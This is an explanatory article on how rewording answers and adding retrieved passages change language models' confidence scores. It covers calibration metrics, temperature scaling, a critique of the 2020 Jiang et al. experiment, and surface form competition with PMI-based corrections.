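# How Rewording Answers and Adding Retrieved Text Change a Language Model's Confidence

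## Confidence, calibration and retrieval in question answering

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. When it answers questions, its wrong answers tend to be as fluent as its right ones, so researchers also extract a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. Rewording the answer or placing a passage of evidence before the question can change this score substantially.

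*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how rewording an answer can change its score. The model must choose whether Addison, who has practised for months for his driving exam and feels ready when he takes it, is best described as excited, careless or devoted. The right answer, "devoted", scored 0.04, but when it was reworded as "dedicated" it scored 0.94. "Commitment" scored 0.11 and "dedication" 0.39, though both are nouns and fit the question badly, so somewhat lower scores may be justified.

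*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the second change, adding retrieved text, with an obscure question: which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013? A 52-billion-parameter model at Anthropic estimated its chance of answering correctly at 18%. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame placed before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. This increase looks appropriate because the article contains the answer, unlike the increase in the Addison example, where nothing about Addison had changed.

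A user who sees only the confidence score will act on it, and so will software. A program that withholds every answer scoring below 0.5 and passes the question to a person would withhold "devoted" and print "dedicated". The problem persists in models newer than those of 2020. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models two accepted forms of the same correct trivia answer and asked how likely each was to be right. On average, the models gave the dataset's main form 0.114 more confidence than its first listed alternative.

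### How a model assigns probability to an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If $X$ is the question and the answer $Y$ consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole string is a product:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the question and the answer so far. To score an answer the model did not write, one feeds it in token by token and reads off the same factors.

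Each token probability is at most 1, so adding a token can never raise their product. Two tokens at 0.8 each give 0.64 and five give 0.33, but the longer answer is not less likely to be true just because it has more tokens. The usual correction is length normalization, which averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. Converting that average back from logarithms gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.8 for both answers. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes length normalization as standard practice because it performs better.

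Averaging only partly solves the problem. "U.S. of A." names the same country as "United States", but it is a much rarer surface form (the particular wording, as opposed to the meaning), and averaging does not correct for that rarity. Averaging can also overcorrect. Suppose "George" has probability 0.3, and "Washington" has probability 0.99 once "George" is there. The product is 0.30 and the geometric mean is 0.54. The geometric mean is higher because "Washington" is easy to predict after "George", not because the model is more certain who the president was.

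When a question comes with a list of candidate answers, one can also divide each answer's string probability by the sum over the list. Raw probabilities of 0.02 and 0.06 become 0.25 and 0.75. This score depends on the other answers in the list, so a right answer can score higher merely because a wrong one is worded oddly. The four Addison scores add up to 1.48, but the probabilities of four different strings after the same input cannot add up to more than 1. The scores are therefore presumably normalized, with each wording scored in a separate list alongside the two wrong options.

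Kadavath and colleagues avoided much of this problem for multiple-choice questions, which, unlike open questions, come with a list of options. They labelled the options with letters and read the probability of "(A)" or "(B)". Each answer is then a single token, so neither its length nor the rarity of its words directly affects the product.

### The confidence scores

Five kinds of score recur in the literature, and they differ first of all in what goes into them.

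| Score | Input | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Token score | The question and one wording of the answer | Probabilities of the answer's tokens, often their geometric mean |
| Verbalized confidence | The question, an answer and a request for a probability | The number that the model writes, such as "80%" |
| P(True) | The question, a proposed answer and the options "True" and "False" | The probability of "True" |
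| P(IK), for "I know" | The question, with no answer | A trained predictor attached to the model |
| Agreement among samples | The question, put to the model many times | The share of sampled answers that match |

Models at first had to be trained to verbalize their confidence. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on about 10,000 of its own arithmetic answers, each labelled with the model's success rate on that type of problem. The labels were crude, since "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low one because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3. Later chat models need only a prompt. Kim and Kang ask for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes such stated probabilities as overconfident and cites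 evidence that models produce them partly by imitating how people write about certainty in the training text.

P(True) is the probability that a model picks the letter for "true" when a multiple-choice prompt shows it a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was near 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved it. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on short-answer tasks.

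To estimate P(IK), the same team added an extra output to the model and trained it on trivia questions. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The input doesn't include an answer, so P(IK) can't change when an answer is reworded or a right answer is swapped for a wrong one. It can change when a passage is placed before the question, as with the rodeo article.

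Agreement among sampled answers can be used to estimate a model's confidence without access to its probabilities. If a model gives ten answers, sampled with some randomness, and seven are "Idaho", the score for Idaho is 0.7. The score can depend on whether answers such as "USA" and "United States" count as the same. Some methods, including semantic entropy, make grouping answers by meaning their central step.

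A confidence score may reflect uncertainty about how an answer is worded or about the answer itself. Lin and colleagues argue that token probabilities express uncertainty over ways of phrasing a claim, so when a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even if the model has the fact right. They point out that a person who calls a vaccine likely to work is talking about the vaccine, not the word. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes lexical uncertainty, which concerns the specific string, from semantic uncertainty, which concerns the answer however it is worded. The 0.114 gap between two correct forms of an answer suggests that verbalized confidence does not reflect semantic uncertainty alone.

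### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of being right: of all answers with confidence 0.7, 70% are correct. In symbols, $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. Real datasets have few answers at any exact value, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the share of answers that fall there:

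$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Take ten invented answers, five of them right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.17. Confidence exceeds accuracy in all three gaps, so this score is overconfident throughout. The ECE alone would not show this because it drops the sign of each gap. Jiang and colleagues use bins of equal width, as do Kim and Kang, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

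The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the ten answers above score 0.18. Lin and colleagues used it, under the name mean squared error, to compare their trained verbalized confidence with a length-normalized token score. Verbalized confidence did better on problems with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208" (0.220 against 0.374), but the token score did better on multiplication and division problems with one right answer (0.104 against 0.155). When a problem has several right answers, they divide the probability between them. This would make the token score too low, and it was indeed very underconfident on these problems.

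AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. The ten answers form 25 such pairs, and the total for the right answers is 21 out of 25, so the AUROC is 0.84. Halving every score would change the ECE but not the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

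If all ten answers instead had a confidence of 0.5, the ECE would fall from 0.17 to 0, the best possible value, because half of the answers are right. But the AUROC would fall to 0.5, the level of guessing, and a user could no longer tell which answers to check. The Brier score, at 0.25, reflects this loss. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) got the same three values in *Calibration Is Not Enough* when they simulated a constant score on 100,000 questions.

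They also found nearly the same thing in practice when they compared ten scoring methods on SciQ, a set of science questions, and averaged the results over 11 models. A score computed from the models' attention (the internal weighting of earlier tokens) had the best ECE, 0.02, but the worst AUROC, 0.55, so anyone choosing by ECE alone would have picked the method least able to tell right answers from wrong ones. A classifier trained on the model's internal state at the end of the answer had the best AUROC, 0.75, and an ECE of 0.15.

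### Retrieved context

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from training alone, without supplied passages. It is named for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge isn't updated after training ends, and it covers rare facts poorly. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplements it by searching a collection such as Wikipedia for passages that match the question and adding the best ones to the model's input. The model then generates its answer from the passages and question together. In the string-probability formula, $X$ now stands for both passage and question, so every factor can change, and an answer's score can change even if its wording stays the same. In the rodeo example, the researchers supplied a relevant article themselves, but a RAG system's search may return a passage that is irrelevant or wrong.

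### Two demands on a confidence score

The first requirement is that a model's confidence should stay the same when an answer is reworded without changing its claim. As answers about Addison, "devoted" and "dedicated" mean the same thing, so either both are right or both are wrong. "George Washington, the first US president" includes more information than "Washington", so it might reasonably get a different score.

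The second demand is that confidence should change when the answer's meaning or the relevant evidence changes. Without this demand, a constant score would be enough, since it meets the first one perfectly. Xia and colleagues built metrics called stability and sensitivity to test the answer side of both demands, because older measures can miss when an estimator ignores the answer. In their simulation, one estimator based its score only on how hard the question was. It still reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, because answers to easy questions are more often right. Such a score helps a user decide which questions to worry about, but it cannot help them choose between two answers to the same question.

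A model's confidence in two answers with different meanings should differ only if one is more likely to be correct. Two different wrong answers, for example, may both deserve a score near zero. A credible passage should raise an answer's score if it supports the answer and lower it if it contradicts the answer.

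## The 2020 experiment that reworded answers and added evidence

Jiang and colleagues tested both rewording and retrieved text on the same models and questions. They found that each made the models' confidence better calibrated, and concluded that language models are sensitive to both input and output. They posted a first version of the paper in December 2020 and published a revised one in September 2021, with more models and different numbers. The figures below are from the published version unless stated otherwise. The models are obsolete, so the experiment now matters mostly for its methods and for a problem in interpreting its results.

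### Models, questions and scoring

Most of the tests used T5, a 2019 model that learned from web text by filling in missing words. The researchers ran their main experiments on the version with 3 billion parameters instead of the largest, which has 11 billion, to save computation. They also used UnifiedQA, which is T5 with further training on many question-answering datasets. For comparison, they gave the same further training to two smaller models, BART (0.4 billion parameters) and GPT-2 large (0.7 billion).

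The questions were either multiple-choice or extractive. For a multiple-choice question, the input contained the question, the lettered options and any accompanying passage. The model scored the text of each option, such as "photosynthesis", rather than its letter, so wording could affect the score. The answer to an extractive question is a stretch of words in a given passage. A passage contains too many stretches to score them all, so the researchers took the ten most likely first tokens, scored stretches that began with them and kept the five that scored highest. For both formats, they divided each candidate answer's probability by the sum of the probabilities of all the candidates on the list.

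The researchers tested on three groups of datasets that they had not used for training or fitting. MC-test mixed science questions with questions about stories and social situations. MT-test, now better known as MMLU, was a much harder multiple-choice collection covering many subjects. Ext-test contained the extractive datasets.

UnifiedQA's confidence was usually close to 0 or 1, including on questions it got wrong. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, the model gave "respiration" a confidence of 1.00 and "photosynthesis" 0.00. On MT-test, the 3-billion-parameter version was right 43.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.222.

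That ECE is worse than it looks, because the researchers computed it over all candidate answers and not only the one the model chose. Suppose a model assigns 100% confidence to one of four options every time and is right half the time. Its ECE over the chosen answers alone is 0.5. The rejected options have confidence 0, and one in six of them is right, so their gap is only 0.17. They make up three quarters of the candidates, so including them lowers the ECE to 0.25. By the same arithmetic, a model with UnifiedQA's accuracy on MT-test and total certainty on every question would score 0.28, which isn't far above UnifiedQA's 0.222.

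Before testing the other methods on multiple-choice questions, the researchers fine-tuned UnifiedQA to compare candidate answers. Their margin-based training penalized the model when the right answer's log probability did not exceed a wrong answer's by a set amount. This alone cut the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.095 to 0.057 on MC-test and from 0.222 to 0.144 on MT-test, with almost no change in accuracy. The researchers used the fine-tuned model as the baseline for rewording and evidence, so the gains reported for those two methods are in addition to the gains from fine-tuning. On extractive questions, margin training hardly helped, and the researchers used the original UnifiedQA as the baseline.

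### Temperature scaling

Jiang and colleagues compared rewording and evidence with temperature scaling, which changes neither the answers nor the input. It only makes a set of probabilities more or less even. Each candidate's probability $p_i$ becomes

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. At $\tau = 2$ one takes the square root of each probability and divides by the new total, so 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. As the temperature rises further, the probabilities approach equality, and as it falls towards 0 the top candidate gets everything.

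The same temperature is used for all questions. Researchers choose it using a separate set of questions with known answers, usually by minimizing the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. This average is high for a model that is often certain and wrong, and a temperature above 1 lowers it.

In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace temperature scaling to a 1958 statistical test by David Cox. They also prove that raising the temperature always increases the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of the distribution over candidate answers. Temperature scaling keeps the candidates in the same order, so it can't change whether the model's top choice is right.

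*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularized temperature scaling by finding that it was the simplest remedy for miscalibration and often the most effective. Researchers still use it on current models. In *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 models were overconfident without task-specific training, and temperature scaling raised the 31-billion-parameter model's score on the paper's main measure by 6.7 points and the 12-billion-parameter model's by 10.0. Many of the trained Qwen models in the same paper had fitted temperatures below 1, which would have made them more confident, so the researchers reset those temperatures to 1.

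### How the researchers reworded the answers

Jiang and colleagues suspected that a model might give a correct answer a low probability simply because of how the dataset worded it. To generate other wordings, they used two translation models to translate each candidate answer into German and back. The first kept the ten best German versions, and the second produced ten English versions of each, making 100 strings with many repeats. They kept the five most frequent distinct strings.

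They then added up the probabilities of these strings and treated the total as the candidate's probability:

$$P(Y') = \sum_{Q \in \text{para}(Y')} P(Q \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the input and $\text{para}(Y')$ is the set of paraphrases of candidate $Y'$. Wrong candidates went through the same procedure, and the totals were divided by their sum so that they added up to 1. The method needs only one of the wordings to have a high probability. This fits what Holtzman and colleagues called surface form competition, the idea that different wordings of the same answer split its probability.

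The Addison scores, such as 0.04 for "devoted" and 0.94 for "dedicated", illustrate the problem the method was meant to solve. Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they computed these scores, either in their paper or in the instructions for their code, *lm calibration*.

The total of 1.48 suggests that the researchers scored each wording in a separate list with "excited" and "careless". If so, the raw probability of "dedicated" must have been several hundred times that of "devoted". That would be odd, because the input listed "devoted" as option C and UnifiedQA had been trained to answer with one of the options. Perhaps they replaced option C in the input too, so the four scores come from four different inputs. Or the scores might be geometric means of token probabilities, which can add up to more than 1. Jiang and colleagues used averaged log probabilities for fine-tuning in the first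 version of the paper, and with averages, part of the difference between "devoted" and "dedicated" could come from how the words split into tokens.

If the lists were separate, summing would work very well here. Ignoring any probability that paraphrases of the wrong options would add, the four wordings together would score 0.94 against the two wrong options, practically the same as "dedicated" alone. But translating an answer into German and back can change what it means or whether it fits the question, as "commitment" shows. The researchers report no check of the paraphrases. Their formula also doesn't add the original wording separately, so that wording counts only if back-translation reproduces it and it is among the five most frequent strings.

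### How they added evidence

For the other change, the researchers searched for the Wikipedia article most relevant to the question using TF-IDF, which ranks articles by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. They then appended the article's first three sentences to the input and scored the candidates again.

The researchers expected the extra text to inform both the model's answer and its confidence. This is plausible for a science question if the opening of an article covers the fact needed, but much less plausible for a question about Addison's driving exam or about a story already in the input. They don't report how often the three sentences contained the answer, so we can't separate the effect of useful passages from that of irrelevant ones in their results.

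### Results

The table shows the multiple-choice results for both sizes of UnifiedQA after margin-based fine-tuning. The last row combines temperature scaling, rewording and evidence.

| Method | MC-test accuracy, 3B | MC-test ECE, 3B | MT-test ECE, 3B | MC-test ECE, 11B | MT-test ECE, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.769 | 0.057 | 0.144 | 0.034 | 0.107 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.769 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.036 | 0.098 |
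| Rewording | 0.767 | 0.051 | 0.122 | 0.035 | 0.092 |
| Evidence | 0.744 | 0.051 | 0.130 | 0.031 | 0.090 |
| All three | 0.748 | 0.044 | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.085 |

On the 3-billion model, both changes lowered ECE on both sets of questions, but temperature scaling lowered it more, especially on MT-test. Combining all three methods gave the best result on MC-test but did slightly worse than temperature scaling alone on MT-test.

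On MC-test, adding evidence improved calibration as much as rewording did, but accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points. The Wikipedia sentences evidently misled or distracted the model on some questions it would otherwise have got right. BART's accuracy also fell with added text, from 0.632 to 0.600. On MT-test, evidence barely changed the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy and raised the 11-billion-parameter model's from 0.485 to 0.493.

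The larger model was better calibrated to begin with, so it had less room to improve. On MC-test, rewording raised its ECE from 0.034 to 0.035, and adding evidence lowered it from 0.034 to 0.031. The paper gives no error bars, and differences this small may well be noise. On MT-test, rewording and evidence each beat temperature scaling, and combining them did better still. This result is the paper's best support for the view that the two methods do something temperature scaling cannot.

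Results for the smaller models were mixed. Rewording cut GPT-2's ECE on MC-test from 0.123 to 0.104, but adding evidence raised it slightly, to 0.126. Rewording cut BART's ECE from 0.090 to 0.084, and adding evidence cut it to 0.089. Temperature scaling cut ECE further, to 0.067 for GPT-2 and 0.064 for BART, and combining it with the other methods didn't improve either result.

On extractive questions, rewording left ECE at 0.114, and evidence reduced it only to 0.110. Jiang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to candidate answers that are harder to tell apart. The model's probabilities were also already more spread out on these questions, with an average entropy of 0.40 against 0.13 on MC-test. Smaller gains would therefore also be expected if the methods worked mainly by spreading out probabilities that were too concentrated.

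### Whether the methods only flattened the scores

The paper's conclusion that the models are sensitive to input and output is literally true, since changing either one changed the scores. The paper also explains the improvements by saying that several wordings give a right answer a better chance and that retrieved documents supply evidence. But the model was overconfident, and anything that evens out an overconfident model's scores can reduce its ECE, even if neither explanation is correct.

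Summing over paraphrases can make the options' scores more equal even when no paraphrase is a better wording. Suppose the model gives one option a probability of 0.90 and three others 0.01 each, so the top option's normalized confidence is 0.97. If the extra wordings add 0.015 to every option, regardless of its meaning, the top option's confidence falls to 0.92. It already had almost all the probability and couldn't gain much, while each of the others more than doubled. If the top option is often wrong, this drop in confidence will look like better calibration.

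Adding text to the input could have a similar effect by making the model less confident in all its answers. The drop in accuracy on MC-test fits this explanation, because a model that answers worse should also be less confident. The drop doesn't show that the added sentences contained useful evidence.

Computing ECE over all candidates makes it especially hard to rule out flattening. If every question has four candidates and one right answer, giving each candidate a confidence of 0.25 yields an ECE of 0, because a quarter of all candidates are right. A high enough temperature brings the confidences arbitrarily close to 0.25 without changing the model's accuracy, because it preserves the order of the candidates.

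The objection also applies when ECE covers only the chosen answers. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) tested temperature scaling on a system that searched Wikipedia and picked answers from the passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, scaling reduced ECE from 0.271 to 0.040. They also computed MacroCE, which averages how far right answers fall below a confidence of 1 and how far wrong answers rise above 0, giving the two groups equal weight. MacroCE barely changed, from 0.436 to 0.425. On another dataset, scaling left every answer's confidence between 0.1 and 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed together. MacroCE has a drawback too, since it counts a confidence of 0.5 as a large error even when the answer has a 50% chance of being right. But it shows that a large drop in ECE can leave users little better able to tell right answers from wrong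 ones.

Accuracy can help test the two explanations for rewording, because summing over wordings can change which candidate comes first and temperature scaling can't. If right answers often lost because of unlucky wording, as "devoted" apparently did, summing should have moved some of them to the top. In the published results, accuracy fell in six of the seven combinations of model and test set and rose by 0.001 in the other. The largest fall was GPT-2's, from 0.450 to 0.436. The Addison example doesn't look typical, then. The test isn't decisive, because poor paraphrases may have pushed as many right answers out of first place as good ones moved into it, and a right answer can gain deserved confidence without changing rank.

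The researchers examined which candidates benefited, counting a candidate as better calibrated if its confidence rose by 20% when it was right or fell by 20% when it was wrong. These candidates belonged to shorter questions than those whose confidence stayed the same (an average length of 187 against 320), and their paraphrases used slightly more varied words. The comparison leaves out candidates whose confidence moved the wrong way. Those would help most in distinguishing the two explanations, because flattening should lower the confidence of right answers that the model had already favored, whereas better wording should mostly raise it. More paraphrases also lowered ECE, with little further gain beyond ten, but that would be expected under either explanation.

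The strong MT-test result for the 11-billion-parameter model is harder to explain by flattening alone, since temperature scaling should flatten at least as well. But the researchers fitted the temperature on the easier training datasets, and that temperature may be wrong for a test on which the model fails half the time. They saw this problem on MC-test, where the temperature fitted for the combined method was 1.35, but 1.13 would have been best for the test questions. They don't report the best temperature for MT-test, so it is unclear whether rewording and evidence would still have done better than temperature scaling if that temperature had been used.

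The same result also depended on the fine-tuning. In the first version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of an answer's tokens during margin training, and in the published version they summed them. With the averaged scores, rewording and evidence each worsened the 11-billion-parameter model's ECE on MT-test from 0.173 to 0.190, and they concluded that neither method worked at that size. With the summed scores, both methods improved it. Because the effect changed direction with a detail of the baseline, it is weak evidence about how language models in general respond to rewording or added text.

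Later work suggests that combining wordings and adjusting temperature are different operations. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, sampled answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and grouped those with the same meaning. At the usual fixed temperatures, the groups' confidence was still poorly calibrated. Fitting the temperature improved both calibration and discrimination, so it still helped after the wordings were combined. Their method applies the temperature to each token before sampling the answers, which can change the relative probabilities of whole answers in ways that the 2020 version could not.

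Jiang and colleagues would have needed controls to separate the explanations for their results, such as summing over unrelated strings instead of paraphrases, or appending the opening of a random article instead of the retrieved one. If ECE had fallen just as much, neither the meaning of the paraphrases nor the content of the evidence could have been the reason. Measuring AUROC would also have shown whether confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Later retrieval studies did vary the content of the passages.

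## The view that one answer's probability is split among its wordings

One response to surface form competition is to sum the probabilities of an answer's paraphrases, as in the 2020 experiment. Holtzman and colleagues say this competition arises because probability is finite, so any probability given to "PC" is unavailable to "computer".

Their main example is a question about what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle", and only "whirlpool bath" makes sense. But if the prompt doesn't list the options, a language model is more likely to write "bathtub", which is also right. The probability on "bathtub" doesn't count towards "whirlpool bath", so a wrong option with fewer synonyms can get a higher probability. In another example, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation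 in North America, but gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

Suppose the question is which piece of furniture seats three people, and a model gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| chair | 0.25 |
| sofa | 0.20 |
| couch | 0.18 |
| settee | 0.04 |
| all other strings | 0.33 |

The most probable string is "chair", but the three words for a sofa have a combined probability of 0.42. If the listed options are "sofa" and "chair", picking the more probable string gives the wrong answer. If the right option is listed as "settee", it scores 0.04, about a tenth of the probability of its meaning. On this view, we can infer little from one wording's low score about how much probability the model gives the answer, unless we also know what share of the meaning's probability goes to that wording. That share differs from word to word.

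The probabilities of an answer's wordings can be added up only if no wording is the beginning of another, or if each probability also covers a marker for the end of the answer. Without that marker, the probability of "United States" already includes the cases in which the model goes on to write "of America", so adding the probability of "United States of America" would count those cases twice.

### Dividing by an answer's general probability

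Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so Holtzman and colleagues looked for a correction that needs only the listed one. They started from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable an answer $y$ becomes once the question $x$ is given:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

The second equality is Bayes' rule. $P(x)$ is the same for every option, so PMI ranks the options by how probable they make the question. The question is a single fixed string, so its probability isn't split among different wordings of the answer.

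In practice, the estimates of $P(y)$ varied wildly, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not learned to score fragments of text without any context. The researchers replaced $P(y)$ with the answer's probability after a short generic prompt, such as "? the answer is:". They called the result domain conditional PMI. Leaving out the logarithm, the score is

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

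where $x_{\text{domain}}$ is the generic prompt. With invented generic probabilities, the furniture example becomes:

| Answer | After the question | After the generic prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 0.25 | 0.0050 | 50 |
| sofa | 0.20 | 0.0020 | 100 |
| couch | 0.18 | 0.0018 | 100 |
| settee | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 100 |

All three words for a sofa now score higher than "chair", and the rare word scores as high as the common ones. The correction works perfectly here because each word has the same share of its meaning's probability in both columns. The share cancels, leaving the factor by which the question raised the probability of the whole meaning, from 0.0042 to 0.42.

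If the shares differ, the correction can fail. A question that mentions an apartment might suggest an American writer and lower the probability of "settee" to 0.01. The ratio for "settee" would then be 25, and "chair" would have the highest ratio. Even with constant shares, the ratio measures how much the question raises an answer's probability, not how probable the answer is. If "chair" had a generic probability of 0.001, its ratio would be 250, higher than that of "sofa", although the chair meaning would still have a probability of 0.25 and the sofa meaning 0.42. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, describe this as a new competition, between questions. An answer that fits many questions has a high generic probability, so its corrected score is artificially low.

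The ratio isn't a confidence score either, since it can be far above 1. Dividing the ratio for "sofa" by the total for "sofa" and "chair" gives 0.67, close to the 0.63 from comparing the two meanings directly. But how close they are depends entirely on the generic probabilities chosen for the example.

Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 test sets from 13 datasets, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Depending on the model, it was best or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of the test sets. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, for the largest GPT-3:

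| Dataset | Raw probability | Length-normalized | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Competition among wordings may not fully explain the 25-point gain on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The correction penalizes any answer that is generally probable, whether or not the other options have synonyms. Sometimes this removes useful information. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, many right answers are stock phrases, so a high general probability suggests that an answer is right. In HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, many wrong endings are strange in themselves, so a low general probability suggests that an ending is wrong.

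The researchers also tried to remove competition altogether. They used COPA, a dataset in which a model must choose between two causes or two effects. Normally the model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". In the flipped version, it scores the same words, "the bar closed", after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". In the normal version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log probability from about −16 to −20, making it about 55 times less likely. In the flipped version, the log probability of "the bar closed" stayed at about −12.

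Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason raw probability did worse than their correction. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Flipping the questions raised the accuracy of raw probability for four of the eight models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged, for an average gain of 0.7 points. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, whereas the correction had reached 89.2% on the original questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original phrasing was more natural. That may be right, but it would mean that flipping the questions changes more than competition.

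*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) examines the reverse direction, which scores each answer by the probability of the question given that answer. Its example is the question "Who barks?", with made-up probabilities of 0.3 for "dog", 0.3 for "puppy" and 0.4 for "cat", so "cat" scores highest. In the reverse direction, the question has a probability of 0.9 after either "dog" or "puppy" and only 0.4 after "cat". The paper offers reduced competition between answers as a hypothesis for why the reverse direction can work better.

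### When competition cannot change the answer

An improvement in accuracy doesn't reveal how much competition there was. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore defined a measure of it. If $G_\ell$ is the set of all strings with the same meaning as option $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself, the amount of competition is

$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell} \bigl[P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\bigr]$$

This is the probability that falls on unlisted synonyms of the options. It can't be computed exactly without knowing all the synonyms, but it can't exceed the total probability outside the listed options. Competition therefore cannot change which option wins if

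$$1 - \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid x) < P(\ell_1 \mid x) - P(\ell_2 \mid x)$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the most probable and second most probable options. Even if all the outside probability belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, it would be too little to close the gap.

In the furniture example, "sofa" and "chair" together have a probability of 0.45, which leaves 0.55 for everything else. The gap between the two is only 0.05, so the condition fails, which means only that competition could change the answer. Here it does, because "couch" and "settee" have 0.22. If "table" and "rug" had that 0.22 instead, the condition would still fail, but "chair" really would be the model's preferred answer.

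Now suppose that listing the options in the prompt raises their combined probability to 0.96. If each option receives probability in proportion to the total probability of all its wordings, "sofa" gets 0.60 and "chair" gets 0.36. If the two strings instead keep their old ratio, "sofa" gets 0.43 and "chair" gets 0.53. In both cases, the 0.04 left for other strings is smaller than the gap between the two options, so competition can no longer affect the choice, but in the second case the model still picks "chair".

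Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on six models and three datasets. GPT-3 curie, GPT-3 davinci and OPT 30B were base models, trained only to predict the next token. FLAN-T5 XXL and davinci-instruct-beta had further training to follow instructions, and text-davinci-003 was among OpenAI's strongest models at the time. The table shows results, in percentages, for prompts that listed the options as text and included one worked example.

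| Model | Probability on the options, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 3 → 71 | 33.9 → 30.8 | 57.4 → 35.4 |
| GPT-3 curie | 3 → 58 | 34.2 → 31.2 | 52.4 → 37.6 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4 → 80 | 38.5 → 38.1 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 3 → 85 | 38.1 → 38.6 | 65.3 → 60.6 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3 → 93 | 34.2 → 52.9 | 69.0 → 87.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 5 → 95 | 47.5 → 64.4 | 71.4 → 79.8 |

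When the prompt didn't list the answer options, at least 95% of the probability on MMLU was outside them, so competition between wordings could have affected almost any answer. Listing the options moved most of that probability onto them. Accuracy rose sharply for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 but fell for OPT and curie. For davinci, it fell 12 points on CommonsenseQA and rose 9 on OpenBookQA.

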